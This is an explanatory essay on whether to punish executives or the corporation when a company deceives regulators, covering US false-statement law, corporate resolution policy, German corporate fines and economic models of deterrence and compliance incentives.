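# Prosecuting individual executives versus penalizing the corporation for deceiving regulators

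## Who the law can punish when a regulator is deceived

Regulators depend heavily on what companies tell them. A car maker tests its own engines and sends in the results, and an aircraft manufacturer explains its control systems to the officials who decide how much training pilots need. The officials check some of this and take the rest on trust. In the United States, as in most countries with comparable agencies, deliberately lying to a regulator is an offence.

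When a company deceives a regulator, the state can punish the people who took part, the company, or both. *Individual liability* means punishing a named person for their own part in an offence, by prison, a fine or a ban from office. *Entity liability* means punishing the company itself, mostly by fines and imposed reforms. Lawyers and economists have long disagreed about how to divide punishment between the two. American policy has also shifted, most visibly in 2015, when Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates instructed federal prosecutors, in what is now called the Yates memo, to focus on individuals from the start of an investigation.

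### The offences

A company can deceive a regulator by making a false statement, such as reporting a lower failure rate than its engineers measured. It can also conceal a fact that the rules require it to disclose, or rig a test the regulator relies on. Volkswagen rigged emissions tests with software that detected when a car was being tested and ran the exhaust controls in full only during the test.

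All of these can fall under the main federal law on false statements, *18 U.S. Code § 1001*. It covers anyone who falsifies or conceals a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device", makes a materially false statement, or uses a document knowing that it contains one, in any matter within the jurisdiction of the federal government. The speaker need not be under oath. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or eight where the offence involves terrorism. Courts generally treat concealment as a crime only where there was a duty to disclose, which may come from a statute, a regulation or the form the company was filling in.

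The Department of Justice's *Elements of 18 U.S.C. § 1001* gives prosecutors a checklist for the offence: the statement or act must be material and within the jurisdiction of a federal department or agency, and the person must have acted "knowingly and willfully". The Supreme Court held in 1995 that a statement is material if it has a natural tendency to influence the agency's decision or is capable of doing so, so a statement can be material even if the agency did not believe it.

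The words "knowingly" and "willfully" in § 1001 describe the required *mens rea*, the guilty state of mind that most crimes require. "Knowingly" means that the speaker knew the statement was false. "Willfully" means, on the reading the Justice Department has accepted since 2014, that the speaker also knew that making the statement was unlawful, though not necessarily which law it broke. An engineer who gets a number wrong by mistake commits no offence under § 1001, even if the mistake was careless.

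Wire fraud is the heavier charge, with a maximum of 20 years in most cases. Prosecutors must prove a scheme to obtain money or property through material falsehoods, the use of an interstate wire communication such as an email, and an intent to defraud. The property requirement is hard to meet when the victim is a regulator. In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a licence a state has not yet issued is not the state's property, so lying to get one is not by itself fraud under the closely related mail fraud law. Prosecutors therefore tend to name someone else as the victim, usually the customers who paid for a product while the truth about it was hidden. In the case against Boeing's former chief technical pilot, they named the airlines.

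The crime of conspiracy to defraud the United States covers agreements to obstruct an agency's lawful work by deceit or other dishonest means, whether or not the government loses money. Prosecutors must show that two or more people made such an agreement, that they intended to obstruct the agency by deception, and that at least one of them took a step to carry out the plan. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The charge fits the deception of a regulator better than wire fraud does, and prosecutors brought it against both Volkswagen and Boeing.

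Each of these charges depends on what a particular person knew and intended, and in a large company that knowledge may be divided among several people. For example, an engineer may know that the test is rigged, while a colleague drafts the application from a summary and a director signs it. Even so, the law treats someone who deliberately causes an innocent colleague to file a false document as if he had filed it himself. It also treats a person as knowing the truth if he strongly suspects it and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. But an executive who neither knew of the lie nor deliberately avoided learning of it has not committed any of the three offences, however badly he ran the company.

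### How a company becomes guilty in the United States

Early American authorities doubted that a company could commit a crime, because it has no mind and so cannot have knowledge or intent. From the late 19th century, courts got around this by attributing an employee's crime to the employer under a rule called *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". The rule requires that the employee acted within the scope of the job and in some way for the company's benefit (Matthew Diehr, The Federal Lawyer, 2018).

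Courts read both conditions broadly. The employee may also have had selfish motives, and the company need not have profited. Suppose a test engineer falsifies a filing, mainly to protect his bonus but also to keep a project on schedule. His company can be guilty of a false statement even if the scheme loses it money. His rank does not matter, and most federal courts would convict the company even if he broke its rules. At least one appeals court, in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), went further and attributed the combined knowledge of several employees to the company, even if no single employee knew all of it. Other courts have been reluctant to do this when the crime requires an intent to deceive.

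This rule is so broad that almost any serious lie an employee tells a regulator at work could support a charge against the company. Whether the company is indicted depends mostly on prosecutors' judgement. The department's guidelines, which Diehr lists in The Federal Lawyer, direct prosecutors to weigh the seriousness of the offence, how far the wrongdoing spread, whether management condoned it, and the company's record, compliance programme and efforts to put things right. They also weigh its disclosure and cooperation, which can earn it leniency, known as *cooperation credit*, and the harm to shareholders and employees who did nothing wrong. Finally, they consider whether prosecuting the responsible individuals would be enough, so the department's own rules treat individual and corporate liability as partial substitutes.

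### Germany: a fine without a crime

Under German law, by contrast, a company cannot commit a crime. Skadden's *Germany Set To Quadruple Maximum Corporate Fines And Codify Statutory Sentencing Criteria* (2026) explains that every crime there requires personal guilt (*Schuld*), which in turn requires the ability to see that one's conduct is wrong and to act on that insight. A company lacks that ability. Almost every other EU country has abandoned the principle that companies cannot commit crimes.

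German authorities can nevertheless fine companies under the *Act on Regulatory Offences* (1987), also translated as the Administrative Offences Act. Section 30 allows a fine when someone in a leading position commits a crime or regulatory offence that breaches the company's duties, or that enriches the company or was meant to. People in leading positions include board members, senior authorised signatories and others who manage or supervise the business. A junior engineer's lie is therefore not enough by itself, though it would be in the United States. Section 130 narrows this difference by making a manager's failure to supervise a regulatory offence if proper supervision would have prevented an employee's offence or made it much harder. The company can then be fined for the manager's failure.

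The fine has two parts. The punitive part is capped at €10 million for an intentional crime and €5 million for a negligent one. The other part takes away the profit and has no cap, because the Act requires the fine to exceed the financial benefit of the offence and lets the authorities go over the statutory maximum to achieve this. In large cases, nearly all the money comes from the second part. According to Skadden, only €250,000 of the €395 million that Munich authorities imposed on an industrial conglomerate for bribery in 2008 was punishment. Volkswagen paid €1 billion in Braunschweig in 2018, of which €5 million was punishment. Readers who see only the totals will greatly overestimate how much these companies lost beyond what they had gained.

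A proposed Corporate Sanctions Act failed under the last Merkel government. In May 2026 the present government sent parliament a criminal law bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafrechts* (2026), which would raise the ceilings on corporate fines to €40 million and €20 million. It would also set the first general criteria for calculating fines, including the company's size, its efforts to uncover the offence and its precautions against new ones. Companies would still not be criminally liable in Germany. According to SZA's *Reform of Corporate Fines* (2026), a client note from a German law firm, the bill had not become law by the end of August and the old ceilings still applied.

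### How a corporate case ends

Few American cases against large companies reach a jury. A company convicted at trial can lose government contracts or licences, so most prefer to negotiate.

- **Guilty plea.** The company admits the crime and has a conviction. A judge sentences it, normally to a fine and often to a period of probation.
- **Deferred prosecution agreement (DPA).** Prosecutors file charges in court but agree to drop them later if the company keeps its terms. It typically admits a statement of facts, pays a penalty and reforms its procedures. The judge has little say: in 2016 a federal appeals court held that a judge may not reject a DPA for being too lenient.
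- **Non-prosecution agreement (NPA).** The terms are much the same, but prosecutors file no charges as long as the company keeps them, and no judge is involved.
- **Declination.** Prosecutors decide not to charge the company, often in return for disclosure and cooperation. (They also decline cases because the evidence is weak, which is a different matter.)

Deferred prosecution agreements and non-prosecution agreements ordinarily protect only the company, so prosecutors can still charge its employees. The Justice Department signed 11 of each in 2017, according to The Federal Lawyer. The 22 agreements cost companies $2.7 billion in total, down from $4.6 billion the year before, and only five exceeded $100 million.

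A plea, a DPA or an NPA may also require the company to pay for a *monitor*, an independent outsider who checks for a set period whether the company is carrying out its promised reforms and reports to the government. Monitors have become rarer. On 10 March 2026 the Department of Justice released its first department-wide corporate enforcement policy, which covers all corporate criminal cases except antitrust. Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) describes the policy as a further step away from monitorships, because prosecutors will not require a monitor for a company that reports its own misconduct and cooperates fully.

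Under the policy, how a case ends also depends on the company's behaviour. A company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates and repairs the damage receives a declination, unless there are aggravating circumstances. It must still surrender its gains and compensate victims, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Department-Wide Message to the White Collar Bar* (2026). A company that reports in good faith but falls short, perhaps because it reported too late, will usually get an NPA of less than three years with no monitor. It also gets a discount of 50 to 75 percent off the low end of the fine range in the federal sentencing guidelines. For all other companies, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, prosecutors keep their discretion over the form of the resolution.

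### Deterrence and the expected penalty

Discounts of this size make sense only if punishment has some purpose besides giving offenders what they deserve. The purpose that dominates this debate is *general deterrence*, the effect of a threatened penalty on everyone who might offend, as distinct from its effect on the person punished. The standard way of thinking about it goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 treated crime as a choice with costs and benefits. A potential offender compares the gain with the *expected penalty*, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability of suffering it. If G is the gain, F the penalty and p the probability, the threat deters a calculating offender only when

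p × F > G, or equivalently F > G / p.

If a deception is worth $100 million to a company and the chance of being caught and punished is one in four, a $150 million penalty has an expected cost of only $37.5 million. The deception is still profitable on average, even though the penalty is larger than the gain. The penalty would have to exceed $400 million to make the deception unprofitable on average.

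A fine deters by itself only if the fine multiplied by the chance of punishment exceeds the offender's gain, and fines under both German and American law can fall short of that. The German rule that the fine must exceed the gain would be enough if the authorities caught every offender. If they catch one in four, a fine slightly above the gain is about a quarter of what deterrence requires. American courts can fine a convicted offender up to twice the gain or twice the loss to others, whichever is greater. If the loss is no bigger than the gain, the maximum fine deters by itself only when the chance of punishment is better than one in two.

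Leniency for companies that report themselves reduces the fine in an attempt to raise the chance that companies are punished at all. Cutting a fine by 75 percent keeps the expected penalty the same only if the chance of paying it quadruples, which is possible only if that chance was 25 percent or less before. The chance may well have been that low for lies to regulators, though nobody can count the lies that were never found.

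The condition also has to hold for whoever makes the decision. A manager who considers misleading a regulator may weigh a bonus, a promotion or a launch date against the risk of prison, and none of these appears in the company's accounts.

Advocates of individual liability want the state mainly to prosecute the people who deceived the regulator, because only people can make such decisions or go to prison. Advocates of entity liability would mainly penalize the company, because it profits from the deception, can pay for the harm and controls the procedures that let the deception happen. Others would make senior managers personally responsible for preventing such deception and punish them if they fail, even without proof that they lied or knew of the lie.

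## The case for prosecuting individuals

When a company lies, someone has usually decided to tell the lie, and advocates of individual liability want that person punished. In *Antitrust Sanctions*, Ginsburg and Wright (2012) quote President Woodrow Wilson, who told Congress in 1914 that every act of business starts with "some ascertainable person or group of persons" and that the penalties should fall on them. Ginsburg, a federal appeals judge, and Wright, a law professor, would shift punishment for price-fixing from companies towards the people responsible.

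In *Why Have No High-level Executives Been Prosecuted*, Rakoff (2014), a federal trial judge in Manhattan, made a similar argument about the 2008 financial crisis. In his view, arguably the most important reason for the lack of prosecutions was that prosecutors had shifted over 30 years or more from pursuing senior individuals to pursuing companies. After the junk bond frauds, he noted, they had convicted the people behind them, up to the financier Michael Milken. He distrusted cases against the company alone because a company is guilty only through the crime of someone who works for it. If prosecutors can prove that crime, they can charge the person who committed it. The main exception is when a court adds together what several employees knew.

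The Justice Department had pointed to the difficulty of proving intent and to the harm that prosecutions might do to the economy. According to Harvard Law School's *Main Injustice*, Judge Rakoff found these excuses "unconvincing", but he did not claim to know that crimes had gone unpunished. When the lawyer Marty Robins concluded from two cases that few if any senior executives had broken the law, Rakoff replied, in a published exchange, that he had no opinion on whether anyone had committed fraud in a given instance. The Yates memo of 2015 gave similar reasons for punishing individuals, chiefly that it deters others and puts responsibility on the right people.

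### Who bears a company's fine

The cost of fining a company falls on people other than the offenders. *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981) traces how it spreads. Shareholders lose first, because their shares fall in value, and lenders lose next, because the company's debts become riskier. If the fine threatens the company's solvency, managers cut costs and lay off workers who had no part in the offence. Where competition is weak, the company may also raise prices to recover the money, passing the penalty on to the people the law was meant to protect. Shareholders may have profited from the crime, so it is fairer for them to bear the fine than for workers to do so.

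Coffee thought that judges understood this and kept fines low. In the case against American electrical equipment makers for a price-fixing conspiracy dating from the 1950s, the average company paid $16,550. General Electric paid the largest fine, $437,500, which was less than 0.3 percent of its net profit for the year. Ginsburg and Wright calculate that the average American antitrust fine on a company later rose from $480,000 in the early 1990s to $44 million in the late 2000s. Judges' reluctance to impose large fines is therefore less of a concern than it was in 1981, but the larger fines also put a greater burden on people who did nothing wrong.

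The shareholders of a large public company could hardly have prevented the offence. They do not supervise employees, they rarely control the board through its annual election, and their lawsuits against directors seldom succeed. They can only keep or sell their shares, and they have a reason to keep them as long as an undetected offence raises profits.

### The deterrence trap

Suppose the state accepts the harm to shareholders and workers and simply sets the fine high enough. Take an invented case, in which a lie to a regulator earns a company $100 million and the authorities detect such lies 20 percent of the time. Even if they fine every company they catch, a deterrent fine must exceed

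$100 million / 0.20 = $500 million.

But the company is worth only $300 million. If the state takes all of it, the expected penalty is

0.20 × $300 million = $60 million,

which is $40 million less than the gain. Raising the threatened fine to $5 billion changes nothing, because the company cannot lose more than it has. A $300 million penalty would be enough only if the chance of detection rose above one in three.

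Coffee called this the *deterrence trap*. In his example, a company with $10 million of wealth can gain $1 million from a crime and has an 8 percent chance of being caught, so the fine would have to be at least $12.5 million to deter the crime. He expected low chances of detection to be common, because the victims of many corporate crimes never learn they were harmed, and because intent is hard to prove in regulatory cases. The gains can also be very large, as when a manufacturer fails to report a design defect and avoids a recall that would cost it many millions.

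Werden, Hammond and Barnett (2011), all three of whom were officials in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, reached a similar result in *Deterrence and Detection of Cartels* using data on real price-fixing. They assumed that cartel members expect to raise prices by 10 percent for six years, and estimated that fines would have to total about twice the cartel's annual sales to deter them. American companies' annual sales roughly equal their net worth, and in 2007 they held only an eighth of that amount in cash. A company that sells little besides the cartel's product often could not pay such a fine even by selling everything it owned.

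Smaller companies are more likely to fall into the deterrence trap. A manufacturer with tens of billions of dollars in assets can usually pay a fine large enough to deter a lie about one product, but a smaller rival may not be able to. Coffee proposed a partial solution called the *equity fine*, in which the convicted company would issue new shares to a fund for crime victims. Because a company's market value usually far exceeds its cash, courts could set higher penalties this way, and existing shareholders would bear the cost instead of workers. But the penalty still could not exceed the value of the company, which in the invented case is too little to deter the lie.

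### What the manager stands to lose

Even when the company can pay, the people who decide whether to lie may be thinking about something else. Coffee describes an early case of emissions cheating at Ford, where engineers tampered with cars undergoing federal certification tests and sent false data to the Environmental Protection Agency. Ford paid $7 million in civil and criminal penalties. He doubted that senior managers had even tacitly approved, because nobody could rig such tests for long without detection. (Volkswagen later did so for years.)

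He blamed the pressure that headquarters puts on middle managers when it sets a profit target and leaves the division to find the means. Suppose a manager thinks he has a 50 percent chance of being fired if he obeys the law and misses the target, and that the authorities have a 40 percent chance of detecting the crime if he breaks it. That risk may be far too high for the company, but the manager may still prefer it because being fired would hurt him directly, while the company's conviction would hurt him only indirectly.

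Fining a company may not be enough to deter its managers, even if, as some economists argue, a large enough fine would lead the company to discipline them. Polinsky and Shavell (1993) showed why in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*. A company can withhold pay, dismiss an employee or sue him, but he may find another job, and the company can collect a court judgment only from assets it can locate. The state can take more from him because it can jail people who do not pay criminal fines, which gives them a strong reason to borrow from friends and relatives. If fines are still too small to deter him, the state can threaten prison from the start.

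In their numerical example, an accident does $500,000 of harm. An employee can reduce the chance of the accident from 4 percent to 1 percent by taking care, which requires effort he values at $2,000. Care is worthwhile for society because it prevents $15,000 of expected harm. Since it lowers the employee's chance of being penalized by only 3 percentage points, it is worthwhile for him only if the penalty exceeds about $66,700. The most the company can do is withhold his wages of about $32,300, so he takes no care, even though the company must pay for all the harm. If the state can fine him a further $100,000, he takes care. The company also benefits, because although it must pay higher wages to people who risk a fine, it pays for fewer accidents, and its expected costs per employee fall from $50,000 to $38,000.

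In this model, raising the company's liability above the harm does no good. A company that must pay for all the harm already has every reason to control its employees, and a larger fine does not let it punish them more harshly. Polinsky and Shavell make an exception where the company may escape liability, and there the fine should rise to make up for undetected cases. They also concede in a footnote that a larger fine might lead the company to monitor its employees more closely, and advocates of entity liability rely on that possibility.

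The model is about carelessness, and the problem is worse when a manager lies. An accident costs the company money, but the company may profit from a lie and so have little reason to punish the manager. As Coffee put it, the company may see its convicted agent as merely an unlucky casualty.

The invented case shows how the decision looks to the manager. He receives a $1 million bonus for the lie, which he keeps. If the authorities detect it, he loses his job and $2 million in future earnings. His expected loss is

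0.20 × $2 million = $0.4 million,

so he lies. To deter him with money alone, the penalty on detection would have to exceed $5 million, which is more than most managers own. Now add the threat of prison, and suppose that he values avoiding it at $5 million. If *q* is the chance that he is convicted and imprisoned once the lie has come to light, his expected loss in millions of dollars is

0.20 × 2 + 0.20 × *q* × 5 = 0.4 + *q*.

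This exceeds the $1 million bonus only if *q* is greater than 0.6, so the threat of prison deters him only if more than 60 percent of detections lead to conviction. If he valued avoiding prison at $10 million, the threshold would fall to 30 percent. All these figures are invented, but they show that a severe sentence does little to deter if prosecutors seldom secure one.

### Why antitrust officials want prison

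Coffee gave two reasons why the deterrence trap does not protect individuals. A manager usually gains much less from the crime than the company does, so a smaller threat can outweigh the gain. And prison still threatens a person who has no more money to lose.

Antitrust officials add that a company can pay a manager's fine but cannot serve his prison sentence. Paying managers' penalties or legal costs, often with the backing of insurance, is called *indemnification*. A senior executive told a former head of the Antitrust Division that the company could take care of him as long as the threat was only about money, but that once it was about his liberty, "there is nothing that the company can do for me". Werden and colleagues, who repeat the story, conclude that fining managers alone would have little effect. Federal law requires convicted people to pay their own fines unless state law expressly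 allows the employer to pay, which many state laws may do.

*Antitrust Criminal Sanctions* (Klawiter, 2010) describes the unequal results for two chief executives, one American and one foreign, who created and ran a cartel in graphite electrodes, which steelmakers use in furnaces. The foreign executive pleaded guilty under a policy that rewarded cooperation. His company paid his fine, and he did not go to prison. The American received a 17-month sentence and had to pay a $1.25 million fine himself.

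Polinsky and Shavell object less to indemnification. They would allow it as long as the employee's and the company's penalties together equal the harm, because the company and its employees would then weigh the benefit of insurance against the weaker incentive to take care. Their argument does not apply in the deterrence trap, where the company cannot pay its share.

Companies can also soften a prison sentence by rewarding the executive who serves it with continued employment. Klawiter, a defence lawyer, reports that foreign executives began to accept short American prison terms from 1999, partly because they expected to keep their careers. Most American companies dismiss convicted executives, but European and Asian companies often do not, and an executive may believe that his job is safer if he "takes one for the team".

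A ban from office would make this harder. Ginsburg and Wright would bar convicted price-fixers from positions where they could offend again. In exchange, they would shorten prison terms, since a ban costs the state almost nothing and a federal prisoner cost about $27,000 a year in 2010. The antitrust officials doubt that this is a good exchange, because they think a lifetime ban might deter less than a year in prison would.

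They rely partly on seeing almost daily, as defence lawyers do, that people facing prison would gladly pay whatever they have to avoid it. This is good evidence that executives fear prison once prosecutors have caught them, but weaker evidence that the fear stops them from offending. The OECD's *Cartels*, a study of sanctions against individuals, reported no systematic evidence that such sanctions deter.

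### What executives actually risk

Published estimates suggest that an American chief executive who commits a corporate crime is unlikely to go to prison. Iwasaki (2019), in *Facts and Fictions of Corporate Executive Accountability*, combined figures from several earlier studies. One study of fraud at large public companies put the chance of detection at about 33 percent. Another examined 306 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements from 2001 to 2014 and found that prosecutors had charged 26 chief executives. Iwasaki therefore estimated an 8.5 percent chance that prosecutors charge the chief executive once a crime is detected. On average, individuals who were fined paid $381,000, and those sentenced to jail got 18 months.

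Iwasaki also counted the money that chief executives lose on their own shares and options when prosecutors charge the company. Such a prosecution lowers the share price by about 11 percent, and each percentage point costs the median chief executive $193,000. The expected penalties are then:

- **Fine:** 0.33 × 0.085 × $381,000 ≈ $10,700
- **Jail:** 0.33 × 0.085 × 18 months ≈ half a month
- **Loss on shares and options:** 0.33 × 11 × $193,000 ≈ $700,600

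These figures are rough. Some of the chief executives had no part in the crime, so the risk for a guilty one is higher than 8.5 percent. The average fine and sentence include junior employees, whose penalties are probably lighter, and the estimate leaves out dismissal and damage to reputation. But the calculation also treats every executive whom prosecutors charge as convicted, and every detected crime as leading to a prosecution of the company.

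Even a large correction would leave the risk far below the level needed to deter the hypothetical manager. If his chance of conviction after detection were 8.5 percent, his expected loss would be $485,000, less than half his bonus. He would be deterred only if he valued avoiding prison at more than $35 million.

Iwasaki concludes that present penalties are probably too small, which supports prosecuting more executives if prosecutors can win the cases. But the estimate also gives some support to entity liability, because by far the largest sum in it comes from the fall in the share price when the company is prosecuted. Chief executives who own a lot of stock may therefore lose more money from a case against the company than from the small chance of being fined personally. A middle manager with few shares would lose much less from such a case.

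### Objections and replies

One objection is that managers who expect to get away with a lie will ignore even a severe penalty. Coffee cites role-playing experiments in which businesspeople took greater risks in small groups than alone. He thinks the most plausible explanation is that groups become too optimistic. If so, managers may put the chance of detection well below 20 percent.

The antitrust officials reply that the threat of prison also raises the actual chance of detection. Under the Antitrust Division's leniency programme, a company that reports a cartel before investigators know of it escapes criminal penalties, and so do its executives if they cooperate. An individual can also apply alone. According to Werden and colleagues, more than 90 percent of the fines imposed since 1996 under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, came from investigations that leniency applicants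 assisted.

This reply is strong for cartels but weaker for lies to regulators. Each company in a cartel must worry that another will confess first, whereas a lie to a regulator can stay within one company, perhaps within one team. Coffee himself warned that price-fixing is easier to expose than safety and environmental offences. It is also easier to prosecute, because proving a secret agreement on prices largely proves intent. People who mislead a safety regulator can often tell themselves, and later a jury, that they made a technical judgement.

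Fear of prison may also make honest people too cautious. Polinsky and Shavell accept that courts make mistakes, and that employees who fear a wrongful penalty may take excessive care or avoid useful work. An engineer might refuse to sign a sound report because a later reader could call one of its estimates a lie. They propose punishing employees only for fault. A careful employee would then be punished only if the court made a mistake, and if everyone took care, the threat of prison would work without anyone being imprisoned. The law on false statements protects employees further, since a careless error is not a crime.

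Secrecy is a harder problem. Someone who has already lied has more reason to hide it if the penalty is prison, although leniency for those who confess helps. Fines on companies do not avoid this problem, because, as Ginsburg and Wright note, a company may also respond to the threat of punishment by spending more on avoiding detection. Senior managers may also prefer not to hear how their subordinates met a target. Prosecutors would struggle to convict them, because an executive who never learned of the lie usually lacks the guilty knowledge that the crime requires. Ginsburg and Wright would therefore also fine and ban directors and officers who negligently failed to prevent price-fixing.

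The last objection is that junior employees will take the blame. Coffee imagines a manager who sees a 75 percent chance of dismissal if he refuses to bribe a foreign official and a 25 percent chance of conviction if he pays. The manager thinks conviction is three times as bad as dismissal, so the two threats are equal (0.25 × 3 = 0.75). If the state punishes only the manager, his superiors can express shock, replace him and put the same pressure on his successor.

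Antitrust prosecutors have reached senior people. Of the 30 individuals they prosecuted in the 2005 fiscal year, 11 were owners, chief executives or presidents and 12 were vice presidents. Junior defendants can also testify in exchange for a lighter sentence. But cartel executives often meet their competitors in person, whereas a director may never see the form that misleads a regulator. Klawiter found that even antitrust prosecutors charged only a limited share of the executives they had publicly excluded from their companies' plea agreements. Coffee concluded that the state must punish the company as well as the manager, and could often use the same evidence against both at a single trial.

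## The case for penalizing the corporation

Punishing only the manager in Coffee's bribery example would leave his successor under the same pressure. Advocates of entity liability would penalize the company because its leaders set pay, targets and reporting lines, and have more reason to change them if employees' offences cost the company money.

In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) make this argument in detail on economic grounds. They concede that corporate liability would mostly be unnecessary if the law could make every wrongdoer pay the full cost of his misconduct. But employees often own too little to pay for the harm, the state finds it expensive to punish them, and some do not respond rationally to threats. The company can often identify the culprit more cheaply than the government can. It also usually has more money to compensate victims, although 35.7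 percent of the organizations convicted of federal crimes between 1984 and 1990 could not afford to pay for the harm.

A company can also make lying less attractive by tying managers' pay to long-run profits, which any later fine will reduce, or by having outside lawyers review what it discloses. Arlen and Kraakman think the best way to encourage such precautions is usually *strict liability*, under which the company pays for every offence by an employee, however careful it was. If its expected fine equals the harm, the company has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it avoids. A court that prescribed the precautions would have to work out which bonuses reward good engineering and which reward convenient test results, and the company is much better placed to know that.

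*Battle for our Souls* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from psychology. It argues that people make most decisions intuitively, in settings their employers shape. It says the best deterrence needs both individual liability and corporate liability that removes the company's expected profit from misconduct and induces it to detect violations, report them and cooperate with investigators.

### When no single employee knew enough

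Sometimes a company does serious wrong although none of its employees knew enough to be guilty of it. *Criminally Bad Management* (Buell, 2017) discusses the faulty ignition switch that General Motors fitted to some of its cars. If a driver's leg knocked a heavy key chain, the engine could turn off, and the airbag would then fail to deploy. The defect probably killed about 124 people. GM failed to identify the problem for nearly nine years while lawsuits and accident reports accumulated. An engineer had corrected the design without recording the change, which misled the company's own investigators. Its lawyers tracked the lawsuits, but nobody alerted the top executives.

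Buell thinks prosecuting the engineer alone would have been inadequate. In 2015 GM forfeited $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement over charges that it had concealed the defect from its safety regulator and committed wire fraud. Prosecutors charged none of its employees.

The *collective knowledge* doctrine is the most direct legal route to convicting a company when knowledge is divided among its employees. In *United States v. Bank of New England*, a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing one teller several smaller cheques at once, and the bank did not file the required reports. The trial judge told jurors that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not escape liability by doing so.

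The collective knowledge doctrine works less well for deception. Suppose an engineer knows the true failure rate of a part, and a colleague who does not know it sends the regulator an older, lower figure. Together they knew the figure was false, but neither intended to mislead anyone, and combining their knowledge does not create an intent to deceive. Even in *Bank of New England*, the jury had to find that the bank acted wilfully, though the judge allowed it to infer this from flagrant indifference to the reporting duty. In 2010 another federal appeals court, in a civil case against the contractor Science Applications International Corporation, refused to let jurors combine the knowledge of innocent employees to find that the company had knowingly made false claims. Prosecutors who accuse a company of lying to a regulator therefore have a much stronger case if they can identify at least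 one employee who lied.

People blame organizations as well as their employees. In *The Blaming Function of Entity Criminal Liability*, Buell (2006) argues that the impulse to blame an organization and the benefit of doing so seem to depend on how strongly the organization influenced the employee. He would narrow the American rule so that a company is guilty only if the employee acted primarily to benefit it. This would spare companies whose employees acted mainly for themselves, but it might also spare some that deserve blame, such as a company whose engineer falsifies a filing mainly to earn a badly designed bonus.

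### A second-best way to reach managers

In his later work, Buell defends corporate liability as a second-best way to influence senior managers. They may be responsible for a reckless organization without having committed a crime, because American law seldom punishes people for failing to prevent someone else's offence. They can also avoid guilty knowledge by staying away from the details, which Buell considers bad management but a good criminal defense.

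Managers who know the details can also be hard to convict. Prosecutors said that Donald Blankenship, the chief executive of the coal company Massey Energy, managed it closely and knew of hundreds of safety violations before an explosion killed nearly 30 miners. The jury convicted him of a single misdemeanour, but not of securities fraud or of conspiring to obstruct the mine safety regulator.

A case against the company threatens such managers indirectly, through their pay, their reputation and their chances of another senior job. As evidence that they take the threat seriously, Buell points partly to what companies spend to avoid the worst outcome. Siemens paid lawyers, accountants and other advisers more than $1 billion while resolving its bribery case. But that was the company's money, so it is weaker evidence of what the managers themselves feared. Buell accepts that the effect on crime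 is hard to establish, and that a well-designed system of civil penalties might work just as well.

### Why a strict fine can discourage self-policing

Strict liability can punish a company for looking for its own offenders. Arlen (1994) analysed this defect in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, and she and Kraakman later developed the analysis.

Suppose that a company's employees commit ten offences a year, that the authorities detect 10 percent of them, and that each detected offence costs the company $100 million. Its expected fines are

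10 × 0.10 × $100 million = $100 million.

The company is considering a compliance programme that would monitor employees and investigate suspicious results. Because employees would be more likely to get caught, they would commit only eight offences. But the programme would also produce records that prosecutors can demand, and the chance that the authorities detect each offence would rise to 30 percent. Expected fines would then be

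8 × 0.30 × $100 million = $240 million.

The two offences that the programme prevents save the company $20 million in expected fines. Expected fines for the other eight rise by $160 million, because the authorities are now three times as likely to find them. The company would therefore be $140 million worse off, even before paying for the programme.

A larger fine makes the problem worse. At $200 million per offence, expected fines would be $200 million without the programme and $480 million with it. The programme would reduce the company's fines only if it cut the number of offences from ten to three or fewer. In a similar example from Arlen and Kraakman, monitoring cuts offences from five to three but raises detection from one in five to one in two, so expected fines rise by half, whatever the size of the fine.

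The argument holds only if the government can learn what the company has found. That is a reasonable assumption in the United States, where a company cannot use the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination to withhold its records. Employees may also come forward, sometimes for a reward.

Even a company that would benefit from deterring its employees may not carry out its threats. Suppose it announces the programme and the employees believe it, so they commit only eight offences. If the company then secretly does no monitoring, detection stays at 10 percent and its expected fines are only $80 million. Employees who understand this have little reason to believe the announcement. Reporting has the same problem. By the time the company discovers a lie, it is too late to prevent it, and reporting it may bring a fine the company would otherwise have escaped.

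### Reduced fines for companies that police themselves

One remedy is to exempt any company that polices its employees properly, so that it would not be penalized for offences it uncovers. But the company would then keep the profit from offences it failed to prevent, and would have less reason to change the pay and targets that encouraged them. *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) likewise opposes exempting a company merely because it has adopted an apparently effective compliance programme.

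Arlen and Kraakman prefer to fine every offending company, but much less if it has monitored, investigated and reported as it should. The reduced fine should equal the harm divided by the chance of detection under good policing. In the invented example, if each offence does $10 million of harm and good policing raises the chance of detection from 10 to 30 percent, the fine falls from the original $100 million to about $33.3 million.

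| | No programme | Programme, full fine | Programme, reduced fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offences | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Chance of detection | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Fine per detected offence | $100 million | $100 million | $33.3 million |
| Expected fines | $100 million | $240 million | $80 million |

With the reduced fine, the programme saves the company $20 million, which equals the harm the two prevented offences would have done. The company gains if the programme costs less than $20 million, and on these figures that is also when the programme is worthwhile for society.

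The penalties must also give the company a reason to report a lie once it has found one. If it reports, it pays $33.3 million for certain. If it stays silent and the authorities have a 20 percent chance of discovering the lie anyway, it expects to pay only $20 million (0.20 × $100 million), so it has no financial reason to report. The fine for companies that fail in their duties therefore has to be higher than $100 million. At $200 million, the expected cost of silence would be $40 million, and the company would report.

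The higher fine also makes a company's threat to monitor believable. A company that announced the programme but did no monitoring would now expect to pay 8 × 0.10 × $200 million = $160 million, compared with $80 million plus the cost of the programme if it monitored. A company that did its duty would never pay the higher fine. But the higher fine works only on a company rich enough to pay it, so the deterrence trap limits this remedy too.

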